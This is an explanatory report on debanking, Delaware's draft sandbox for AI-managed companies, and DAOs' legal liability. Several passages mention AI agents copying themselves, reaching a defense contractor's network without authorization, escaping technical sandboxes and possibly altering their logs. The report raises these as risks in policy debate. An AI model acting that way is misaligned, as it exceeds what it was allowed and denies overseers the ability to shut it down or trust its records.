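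There is less evidence of AI agents making a company's decisions. In a later ClawBank demonstration, Conder told two agents to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* reports that the agents chose to trade a logo. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* describes an agent that applied for a loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and was to manage the repayments. These agents made choices a manager would usually make, but a human set the goal for the logo deal, and each account relies on what the firms said about a single transaction. Neither shows an AI agent running a business for months, dealing with unhappy customers and deciding what to do when money runs short.

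No one has publicly demonstrated a company that has no human responsible for it. The borrower at Bank of Bots had a human operator who passed the identity check, and Meow requires a human owner for every account. Patibanda-Sanchez's remark is reasonably accurate on this point. Delaware still requires an authorized signer and a human contact, even if software enters their names.

The lack of a known example is only weak evidence that none exists, because a company with no members would look like any other LLC in the public register. Bayern has shown that a founder might be able to give up control of a company without ending it, but removing herself from the record of how the company began would be much harder.

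## The view that the gates burden the weak more than the strong

A bank can refuse or drop a customer who has told the truth about who she is and broken no law. On this view, the gates mostly stop people who are honest, poor or out of favor. A rich client can hire lawyers to answer the bank's questions or try five other banks, and a dishonest one can pay a nominee to apply. The three people in Ohio can have their AI agents prepare a flawless application, but the bank still decides whether to accept it. AI would let small groups do more with a bank account without making it easier to get one, and control would stay with banks and the governments that can punish them.

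### Why banks refuse lawful customers

A bank is de-risking when it refuses or closes whole classes of accounts because the risk of penalties outweighs the profit. Suppose the health service's account would earn a bank $200 a year, but each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the account turns out to have carried criminal money and the bank has to pay a $5 million penalty. The expected penalty is $5,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or $500 a year, so the bank expects to lose $300 a year on the account. It would break even if the chance were 1 in 25,000.

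With 10,000 such customers, the bank would earn $2 million a year and expect one $5 million penalty. If it can't tell which customer will cause the penalty, it does better to close all 10,000 accounts, even though nearly all the customers are honest.

A bank can profit from a bigger customer even if that customer is riskier than a smaller one. If an account earns the bank $20,000 a year, its owner could be ten times as risky as a smaller customer, at an expected cost of $5,000, and the bank would still come out $15,000 ahead.

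The bank could investigate before deciding. If a $400 review of the health service cut the chance of a penalty to 1 in 100,000, the expected cost would fall to $50 a year, and the bank would recover the price of the review during the third year. Few banks would wait that long for a customer who may leave. But cheaper reviews could help small groups get accounts. If software cut the cost of the review to $10, the account would be worth having to the bank in its first year, provided that regulators accepted the software's work.

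New organizations do badly when a bank weighs the risk of an account against the income it would bring, because they have no history from which the bank could estimate the risk. Foreign links add people and companies for the bank to check, and an unusual business is harder to compare with others. A small charity that sends money to partners in a war zone may have all of these problems and bring the bank little income. The bank can decline the account without the registration law that a government may need to restrict such a charity.

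A review of the nine largest national banks in the United States gives some support to the claim about size. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises these banks, found that restrictions on certain industries may have fallen disproportionately on smaller businesses, while exceptions "preserved lucrative relationships," according to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*.

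### Why the customer seldom learns the reason

When an American bank suspects that a payment involves crime, it may have to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, since that could compromise an investigation. Many banks have treated this rule as a reason to tell customers nothing.

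FinCEN's *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026), which four other federal agencies joined on September 2, corrects that reading. The secrecy covers the report and its existence, but not the facts behind it. National Law Review's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Clarify SAR Confidentiality Requirements* explains that a bank may discuss the dates and amounts of suspicious payments, ask where money came from, or say that it closed an account over suspected fraud. But the bank doesn't have to do any of this. In *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (2026) argues for such a requirement.

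The OCC also concluded that secrecy alone didn't explain how little the nine banks told their customers. A bank has little reason to explain a decision about a $200 account, because an explanation takes staff time and gives the customer something to dispute. But without one, a customer whom the bank has confused with somebody else can't correct the mistake and may have the same problem at the next bank.

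### The WikiLeaks blockade

In November 2010, WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 US State Department cables. Visa, MasterCard, PayPal, Bank of America and Western Union soon stopped handling donations to it, according to Truthdig's *WikiLeaks Claims a TKO Over Visa in Iceland*. These private companies chose to do so without a court order.

DataCell, which collected the donations, was processing about 70,000 euros a day just before the cutoff, its chief executive told Reuters in an interview carried by VINnews. WikiLeaks claimed that the blockade cut off 95 percent of its donations and cost it more than $20 million. Finextra's *Icelandic court orders Valitor to process WikiLeaks donations* reports that within a year WikiLeaks stopped publishing to concentrate on fighting the blockade. Its estimate of the loss is probably too high if it assumes that donations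 would have stayed at their peak after interest in the cables faded.

The legal remedy came from contract law. DataCell had an agreement with Valitor, an Icelandic card processor, that expressly mentioned its work for WikiLeaks, and Valitor ended it. The first ruling against Valitor came in July 2012 and the Supreme Court of Iceland's final judgment on April 24, 2013, according to The Green Sheet. Valitor had to resume processing or pay 800,000 kronur (nearly $7,000) a day, according to The Reykjavík Grapevine. Card donations reopened in 2013. In 2019, a district court awarded DataCell and WikiLeaks's publisher about 1.2 billion kronur ($10 million), and Valitor planned to appeal. The source for the award is weak because it is a repost of press reports on a blog, cyberianz (2019).

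WikiLeaks was out of favor, but it brought the card companies far more business than a $200 customer would. Money explains their decision to drop it only if they feared a much larger loss from keeping it. WikiLeaks got its card payments back partly because DataCell could afford to go more than two years without them and had a contract that named the donations. A small group whose bank may close its account at will would have had a weaker case and less money to pursue it.

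### Canada's account freezes

In early 2022, protesters against COVID-19 restrictions filled downtown Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks and blocked border crossings. On February 14, the federal government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) took effect the next day and required banks, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and payment firms to stop serving any "designated person." The term covered anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in activities that the emergency regulations banned, even without a conviction or court order.

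The order also protected firms from civil lawsuits for complying, so a customer whose bank mistakenly froze their account would have had trouble claiming damages.

Isabelle Jacques, a senior finance official, told a parliamentary committee that firms had frozen about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products, worth about C$8 million (testimony on openparliament.ca). A single payment company held C$3.8 million of that, so the others averaged roughly C$15,000 each. She said the firms relied largely on information from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and had unfrozen everything by February 24. An official statement of February 25 on openparliament.ca (2022) put the count at about 260 accounts and C$7.8 million. The freezes could also reach people who held cryptocurrency. Police gave exchanges 170 Bitcoin addresses, according to the RCMP's *Law Enforcement Actions under the Economic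 Emergency Measures Order (Emergencies Act)*.

The government called the measures targeted, proportional and time-limited, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that invoking the Emergencies Act had been unreasonable and beyond the government's powers. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) agreed on January 16, 2026. It accepted that the economic order had a pressing purpose, but held that making firms report customers' property to the police without a warrant was an unreasonable search. That holding concerns the reporting, while the freezes lost their legal basis because the court found that the government had no power to declare the emergency.

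The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22 to hear the government's appeal, with deadlines for written arguments running into May 2027, according to the docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal* reports that two of the challengers, Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, had their accounts frozen.

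The customers in Ottawa had already passed their banks' checks, which shows that passing once gives no lasting security. The freeze lasted nine days at most, but the first ruling against it took nearly two years. A group that depends on one account for rent or computing power could fail long before a court decided in its favor. Still, the government targeted these people for taking part in blockades it considered dangerous, not for being poor or new, and a wealthy organizer would have been just as exposed to the order.

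### The American dispute over politics

In the United States, complaints about account closures have come mostly from conservatives and cryptocurrency firms. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14331 against "politicized or unlawful debanking," which means restricting services over a customer's beliefs, or over a lawful business the bank dislikes for political reasons. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directed regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and examination manuals. The order also required them to review banks' past policies and take remedial action, including fines, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices*.

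Reputation risk is the danger that a bank's conduct will harm its public image for reasons not clearly and directly related to its finances or operations. In April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued a final rule that bars both agencies from criticizing or punishing banks over it. The agencies said the concept had not helped predict bank failures and had made examinations subjective, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC issue reputational risk final rule* (2026). The rule took effect on June 9. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar one in February.

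The rule binds only regulators and, according to the FDIC (2026), places no obligations on banks, so a bank may still turn away a customer it finds embarrassing. The rule also does not change the penalties for money laundering. In the illustrative calculation, the health service would still cost the bank $500 a year in expected penalties and bring in $200.

On October 14, 2026, the OCC published its review of nearly 100,000 complaints, hundreds of individual decisions and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. It found that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine banks had policies that may have limited customers' access because of their beliefs or lawful business. Some policies required extra approval for businesses such as coal mines, gun makers, tobacco sellers and cryptocurrency firms. CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* reports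 that WePay, a payment company that JPMorgan Chase owned, closed the accounts of several merchants who sold Trump merchandise. JPMorgan replied that WePay's processes had fallen short and that the business no longer operates. The OCC also found that some banks had refused organizations that leaned Democratic.

*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) quotes the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, calling the OCC's report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. The report's findings are more cautious. The OCC could not work out how many customers the banks had debanked, and it did not say that the practices were necessarily illegal. The report is good evidence that the banks' policies left room for staff to consider a customer's unpopularity, but weak evidence of how often they did so.

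The findings also don't fit neatly into a simple division between weak and strong, since an oil company can be rich and out of favor. A small gun shop may fare worst, because the policy makes it a troublesome customer and it earns the bank too little to justify an exception.

All nine banks have since adopted or revised fair-access policies, although the OCC doubted that the changes would limit subjective judgments much. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said on the day of the report that it would investigate whether the banks had broken consumer law. Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities* (2026) says that the OCC is considering a rule against discrimination by banks, and guidance on how anti-money-laundering law applies to certain customers. The guidance could matter more than the rule to the three in Ohio, because it might change how risky the bank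 thinks it is to accept them.

### Risk, cost or dislike

Banks say that refusals mostly reflect risk. In *Closing the book on account closures*, written for the American Bankers Association, Trew (2024) says that involuntary closures are rare, that banks compete hard for customers, and that the law makes banks responsible for detecting criminals' money. Trew cites the 95.5 percent of American households that have an account. That figure is reassuring about households, but it doesn't cover new companies or charities that work abroad. Gould accepts part of the banks' case, saying that they need not serve everyone if they judge customers by objective measures of risk.

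This reply works better against the charge of political bias than against the charge that gates burden the weak. A bank that ignored politics and decided only by the arithmetic would still refuse small customers and keep large ones.

Complaints can't show which explanation is right, because they leave out customers who were accepted and those who gave up without complaining. Regulators would need each bank's full record of applications and account closures, including the income it expected from each customer and the evidence of risk it had. If banks treated customers with the same expected income and risk differently depending on their politics, cost could not be the whole explanation. Researchers could also send banks matched applications that differ in one detail, as others have done with firms that sell shell companies.

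The June 2026 rule offers another test. If banks had been refusing unpopular industries mainly to satisfy examiners, those refusals should fall from that date, while refusals of small foreign-linked customers should barely change. It would also help to know whether people whom banks turned away later appeared in criminal cases more often than similar customers whom banks accepted. If they did not, the refusals were not catching much crime. Cheaper checks would help small groups with AI agents open accounts if cost is the obstacle, but would do little for a group that the bank or the government dislikes.

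## The view that AI-run companies should be let in on conditions

AI agents already do business, and people who hold the fourth view doubt that a ban would stop them. According to Quinn, an AI agent called Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff for Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. If agents will trade anyway, a state might do better to offer them a kind of company that people can sue, that officials can close, and that must hold some money to compensate anyone it harms.

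### What supporters hope to gain

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a company run by an agent gives victims "a defined target" and makes the agent's conduct visible and traceable. They compare it with the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation, which people also contested at first. Lawmakers designed both of those for humans to run, however. Delaware also has a financial reason to support the new entity. Registered companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, told a meeting in June that a new kind of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues."

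Other supporters worry more about telling AI agents apart than about where they trade. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve her home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built by other firms. Three months later the FBI visits because her network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one authorized the link between the two networks.

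Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identification for AI agents. Thin identity ties each action to a human, much as know-your-customer checks tie payments to a customer. Thick identity identifies an AI agent, or a group of agents, with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on whichever one caused the harm. They want thick identity as well because agents will often act in ways their owners neither see nor approve, and suing the owner may then do little to change the agents' behavior.

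Their solution is the "A-corp," a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and sue, so the agents could use these rights without being legal persons. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the manager could pass limited permissions to other agents. Without the certificate, nothing an agent did would count as the company's act. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might spend the company's money on something else. They think each A-corp would become a stable unit that responds to fines as a rational business would.

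The A-corp would answer the objection that software has nothing to lose if agents do behave this way, but so far that is only a prediction. The certificate is also better suited to contracts than to injuries, because an agent doesn't need one to use a neighbor's network. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough and consider making A-corps compulsory.

A more modest proposal would give AI agents identifiers without changing their legal status. Arbel and colleagues say the approach in *IDs for AI Systems*, by Alan Chan and others, could provide thin identity but not thick identity. Identifiers would matter more as agents gained access to money. A commentary in Fortune (2024) described developers as trying to build "digital economic actors" that can search the internet now and use their owner's bank account later.

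With an identifier, the customer who took the wrong dose would know whose agent gave the advice, and so whom to sue. With an A-corp, she would also know the owner's name, and a court could take money that the agent would otherwise use for its own purposes. With Delaware's company, she would have a fund to claim against, but the company would usually protect the owner from liability.

### What the Delaware draft requires

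In July 2025, Delaware announced an AI sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms can operate under relaxed rules. It would cover fields including corporate governance, health care and financial services (Delaware News, 2025). A subcommittee of the state's AI commission worked on a bill drafted by John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) is dated June 2 and lists no sponsor. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a type of company whose manager must be an AI agent.

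An AIC has exactly one member, which must supply its capital. The draft's general rules let a human or a Delaware company be the member, but its trial rules allow only companies. The three in Ohio could apply through the Delaware LLC they already own. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, and it dissolves if it loses its member, so Bayern's companies with no human owner couldn't take this form. But the draft doesn't expressly require the member company to have human owners.

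An AI agent could manage an AIC but couldn't start one. Government Technology reported that Patibanda-Sanchez had asked the commission in 2025 whether an AI tool should be able to form an LLC. The draft has the member form the company and puts the member's name on the public certificate, which Delaware doesn't require for an ordinary LLC. Whoever signs a filing affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate, and anyone signing for the member must also affirm that they are authorized to.

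Unlike an ordinary LLC, an AIC can't act as its own registered agent, because its agent must also serve more than 50 companies that aren't AICs. Like other agents of that size, the agent must generally have a human in its Delaware office during business hours. It must also hold contact details for a "member representative," who must be a living human.

During the trial, an AIC could deal only with other organizations. The health service could therefore sell dosing advice to a clinic but not to a patient. It would first have to tell the clinic that the trial was temporary, that Delaware didn't endorse it, and where to complain. The draft doesn't require anyone to tell the clinic's patients.

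Banking is the only business the draft forbids outright. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" and added that he didn't believe a company would do that. An applicant may ask for exemptions from Delaware's regulations and licensing rules, but the agency that enforces a rule can refuse. An exemption from medical licensing looks unlikely, because a Delaware law in force since April 2026 bars nonhuman entities from holding a physician's or nurse's license, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

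### What an AI agent is presumed to know

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. Under the draft, a court would presume that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent stores or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training." It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily careful person would have foreseen.

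Suppose the health service's agent tells a clinic that a physician has checked its advice, but its own records show that none has. The clinic could prove from those records alone that the AIC knew the statement was false, without explaining what happened inside the model.

Read literally, these presumptions might mean that an AIC "knows" every drug interaction its agent could work out from its training. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says it is uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice, and the draft doesn't specify what would rebut them. The presumptions apply to the AIC and its agent but not to the member, so they would help a victim win a judgment without giving her anyone richer to collect it from.

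### Who could stop a trial

Each applicant must swear that it is technically able to shut down its AI agent. The sandbox administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone she chooses, could suspend a trial immediately and order the AIC dissolved. The administrator would need reasonable grounds to believe, for example, that the member had broken a criminal law or was about to. A creditor or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital.

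A member could appeal the administrator's order to the sandbox committee, which would also decide whom to admit. The committee would have ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. The Secretary of State, her two appointees and the governor's four appointees would hold seven of the ten votes. The draft allows no appeal if the committee itself suspends a trial or refuses an applicant.

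Each test could last up to 24 months, but the sandbox would close after 30 months, so a company that began more than six months after the sandbox opened would get less than the full period. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

### Where the draft still needs a human

An AI agent would run the business from day to day, but the draft leaves several other jobs to people or to the member.

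| Step | Who must act | Must it be a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to the sandbox | A point of contact | Yes |
| Forming the AIC and making most later filings | The member or someone signing for it | The draft doesn't specify |
| Receiving legal papers | An officer, director or managing agent at the registered agent's office | Yes |
| Acting for the member | The member representative | Yes |
| Suing in the AIC's name | The member | Only through whoever acts for the member |
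| Running the business when there is no AI manager | The member, which has 30 days to appoint a new one | Only through whoever acts for the member |
| Winding up | The member, the last member's legal representative, or a receiver | In practice, yes |
| Admitting and suspending AICs | The committee and the administrator | Yes |

A human would presumably sign the filings, since the member is a company during the trial and current law doesn't treat software as an agent that can act for a company.

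Under the draft, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. The agent could recommend suing and prepare the papers, but it couldn't decide to sue. This is narrower than supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction, and Zeberkiewicz listed filing lawsuits among the things an agent could do.

Other limits would still apply. An AIC must hold cash or short-term securities, so in practice it would need a bank account, and the bank would ask which humans were behind the member.

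### What a victim could recover

The draft sets five tests of adequate capital. An AIC must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or close equivalents. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set.

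If the minimum is $250,000 and the health service's AIC owes $400,000, its assets must exceed the sum of the two, $650,000, and include at least $250,000 in cash or close equivalents.

Suppose a clinic follows the AIC's advice, and an injured patient wins a judgment of $3 million. The AIC has just over $650,000, no insurance, and $400,000 in other debts. If all its creditors rank equally, they each get about 19 cents per dollar owed, so the patient gets about $574,000. If the other creditors hold security for their $400,000, they are paid first and she gets about $250,000. Legal costs would reduce either amount.

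She would still recover much more than the customer who could sue only an LLC with $40,000. But she would be more than $2.4 million short unless the member had to pay.

The member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The member would also remain liable for its own conduct, so the patient could argue that the LLC had been careless in choosing or testing the agent.

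If none of these applied, the case could depend on how much money the AIC had when its agent gave the advice. If the AIC had adequate capital, the member isn't liable merely because the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. With only $200,000 in cash that day, the AIC would be $50,000 short and the member would lose that protection. The patient would still have to prove that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent, but the member could end up owing the remaining $2.4 million, so it has a strong reason to watch the AIC's balance.

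Another clause might make the member pay anyway. It requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized," and creditors can enforce this duty. Once the patient's claim raises the AIC's liabilities to $3.4 million, the AIC needs more than $3.65 million in assets, so the member would have to add about $3 million. If a court read the clause that way, the member would have little limited liability. A court might avoid this reading because the draft also provides that members don't owe the AIC's debts merely because they are members. The draft doesn't explain how to reconcile the two rules.

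Even if the member owed the money, it might be unable to pay. During the trial, the member is itself a company. The draft requires it to prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but not to keep that capital afterwards. If the three had since taken the money out of their LLC, the patient would have to persuade a court to make them pay personally.

The capital rule would still limit how many AICs a small group could set up. At the minimum of $250,000 each, a hundred AICs would need $25 million in cash or close equivalents, however quickly AI agents prepared the filings. The rule would also exclude many small groups that had no intention of harming anyone but couldn't raise $250,000.

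### The dispute over the liability shield

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business with a liability shield, but WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as telling Bloomberg Law, "We're not trying to shield liability," and saying that the state wanted to define where liability falls. The two descriptions are compatible, because a rule that makes the AIC liable and protects its owner provides a shield and also defines where liability falls.

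David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that the idea "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability." Firms can already put an AI agent in an ordinary LLC, without a committee's approval or a fixed minimum capital. They would have little reason to accept the AIC's conditions unless they got something extra, such as an exemption from a regulation or better protection for the owner.

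TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that the draft might be an attempt to give firms that use AI agents "legal certainty." But he thought the most likely result was "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason behind it. The clause on instruments and agents gives some support to his criticism, because a company that would otherwise be liable for a faulty program could put it in an AIC and limit its loss, if the AIC had enough capital.

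Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that Delaware had no overall plan for the harm AI-run companies might cause. He hoped officials would keep hazardous businesses out but saw nothing in the proposal to ensure it. Fasken asks whether some businesses should need more capital, insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. A $3 million insurance policy would have paid the patient in full, but the draft doesn't require one.

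Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, defended the draft in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. She said AICs in the trial wouldn't deal with the general public. The draft includes that limit, although it wouldn't protect the clinic's patient. She also said an attorney would review the AI agent's logs. The June draft requires the agent to record its actions and lets the administrator inspect the records, but it doesn't mention an attorney. Fasken describes another safeguard missing from the June draft, which would have the agent check each action against built-in limits before taking it.

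State Senator Stephanie Hansen said that recent incidents of AI agents going rogue gave her "a lot of pause." Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, replied that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware was proposing a legal sandbox. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall.

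Callahan is right that the two kinds of sandbox differ, but Delaware's still depends on the member being able to switch off its agent. Dissolving the AIC wouldn't stop an agent that had copied itself elsewhere. Fasken raises a similar concern about the logs, which an agent might be able to alter before officials saw them. In background material that WHYY obtained, Norm Ai executives acknowledge that the behavior of AI agents "may not be fully predictable."

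Frank Burns, another state representative, told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models and that the plan was a way to bring in more fees. Governor Matt Meyer has defended the plan, telling a WHYY call-in program that the technology was coming and that the state should put "some loose regulation" around it while keeping some human control.

### Congress and the 2027 session

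In late October, Representative James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer about the proposal. He feared it would protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he also warned of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs," by November 9.

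The concern about capture has some basis. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework, and its founder announced the plan with the official who would run the sandbox. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid the firm $10,000 for consulting in September. That is a small sum, but the Department of State declined to tell WHYY what agreements it had with the firm. The draft would also exempt the records of sandbox applicants and participants from the state's public-records law.

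Meyer noted that Comer had written just before an election, and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the incoming Congress as Democratic, so Comer will probably lose his chairmanship in January. Burns, a Democrat, said concern about AI wasn't partisan. He also warned that Delaware could lose its business of registering companies if the federal government took over corporate law.

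As of late October, the full AI commission still had questions about the draft and hadn't sent it to the governor or the legislature. Legislators could take it up when they return in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber to pass. The sandbox would open within six months of enactment.

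## Whether an organization can avoid having answerable members

Delaware's proposed AIC would have a named owner, but decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) have tried for about ten years to do business without one. A DAO is a group that holds funds and votes through programs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Many DAOs never register anywhere, so they have no formation filing that names an organizer and no registered agent to receive legal papers.

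### How a DAO works

Lido, which three people founded in 2020, is a well-documented example because an investor sued it. The following account of its business comes from the investor's complaint, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized it in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency and posts it as collateral for checking transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, which earns rewards. Customers get 90 percent of the rewards, the operators who check the transactions get 5 percent, and Lido keeps 5 percent. With more than $30 billion pooled, Lido's share is about $50 million a year.

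The founders issued one billion tokens, called LDO. They put 36 percent into Lido's treasury and divided the rest among themselves and early investors. Holders get a vote for each token and can propose actions, such as hiring a contractor or choosing a new operator. In many DAOs, a program then carries out the proposals that pass, including any payments from the treasury.

Those who buy more tokens get more votes, so voting power can be very unequal. The investment firm Paradigm bought 100 million LDO tokens, while Andrew Samuels, the investor who sued, bought about 132 tokens. Paradigm therefore had roughly 758,000 times as many votes as he did.

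Holders may also have less control than the voting rules suggest, because somebody often keeps private keys, the secret codes that can move funds or change the programs. At a DAO called bZx, a single developer's keys gave access to all the assets on two of the three blockchains it used. Other DAOs divide this power, for example by requiring signatures from any three of five keyholders, a "3-of-5" arrangement. CryptoPotato's *Justin Sun Scores Court Win Against World Liberty Financial* reports that Sun, a crypto entrepreneur, accuses World Liberty, a project linked to President Trump, of freezing his tokens. He alleges that an anonymous "guardian" address and a 3-of-5 group control the project. World Liberty rejects his accusations. If Sun is right, a list of who voted would not identify the people in charge.

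### Partners by default

The law of organizations still applies to a group that does business without registering. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership." Unless otherwise agreed, each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. Most states have a similar rule.

Their LLC protects the three people in Ohio from the liability that partners have for a business's debts. If they had started selling health advice without forming one, they would probably have been partners, and the customer with the $2 million judgment could have pursued any one of them for whatever the business couldn't pay. That partner could then have asked the other two to pay their shares, but would have had to cover those shares too if they had no money.

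The founders of bZx, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, gave up that protection. According to *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, they had controlled bZx, a service for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed funds, through an LLC. In August 2021 the LLC transferred its assets to a DAO and dissolved. Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community."

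Three months later a hacker emailed a bZx developer a Word document containing malware, obtained his keys and took about $55 million. The DAO voted to compensate users partly with "debt tokens," which it would gradually buy back. Nineteen users, who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each, sued the DAO and several alleged members for negligence. The plaintiffs said full repayment would take thousands of years.

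In March 2023 the court allowed the main claims in the bZx case to go ahead. Token holders could propose and vote on how to spend the DAO's treasury, and could vote to distribute it among themselves, much as a corporation pays dividends. The defendants objected that holders had only narrow powers, but the court answered that a partner need not control the whole business. The defendants also argued that unlimited liability for every holder would be a radical change. The court was unsympathetic because bZx's controllers had chosen not to register the DAO as an LLC or similar entity.

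On this reasoning, anyone who held a bZx token was a partner. The plaintiffs could therefore pursue Kistner, who had taken part in decisions that only token holders could make, and two investment companies that had allegedly done the same. The court dismissed the claims against two LLCs that the founders had controlled, because nobody had alleged that either held tokens. It also dismissed Bean from the case, although it found the claim that he was a partner plausible.

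Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes the ruling as apparently the first on a DAO's status under state law. But the court was deciding only whether the case could continue, and Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that the court had to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

### Serving papers through a chat box

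By then bZx had a successor, Ooki DAO, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, had sued the DAO, accusing it of running an illegal trading platform. The CFTC had settled with Bean, Kistner and their LLC in September 2022. About 1,200 blockchain addresses held Ooki's token and the DAO listed 103 members, according to Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules*. The CFTC couldn't find anyone to accept legal papers for the DAO, so it posted its complaint in the help chat box on Ooki's website and in the forum where members discussed proposals.

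In December the judge told the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as well, because they had held tokens. CoinDesk's *bZeroX Founders Are No Longer Part of Ooki DAO, Lawyer Says* (2022) reports that their lawyer said he could accept the papers for the two men but not for the DAO, because their settlement barred them from taking part in the DAO. The court still found that the DAO had received "actual notice," according to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*. It treated Ooki as an unincorporated association, a group that a plaintiff can sue under its own name even if it never registered.

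Nobody went to court to defend Ooki DAO. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto investment firm Grayscale, suggested this was because anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. An LLC's owner can hire a lawyer for the company without taking that risk.

The CFTC won by default in June 2023, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, 2023). The CFTC (2023) announced permanent bans on trading and registration, and said the order also covered firms that provided Ooki's web hosting or domain name. Those firms have names and addresses, so a court can punish them for disobeying. Copies of Ooki's programs could still run on a blockchain after its website disappeared,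 but ordinary customers would have more trouble finding and using them.

The judgment is much weaker evidence that a DAO's members will pay, because it was against the DAO and no member had contested the CFTC's account of how Ooki worked. Bancor DAO, which ran a crypto trading service, also ignored a summons that investors posted on its forum, in January 2024. Digital Money Box's *Texas court issues judgment against Bancor DAO after it ignored summons* calls the result a judgment, but the passage it quotes from the court clerk records only that Bancor had failed to respond.

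### Which investors a court could reach

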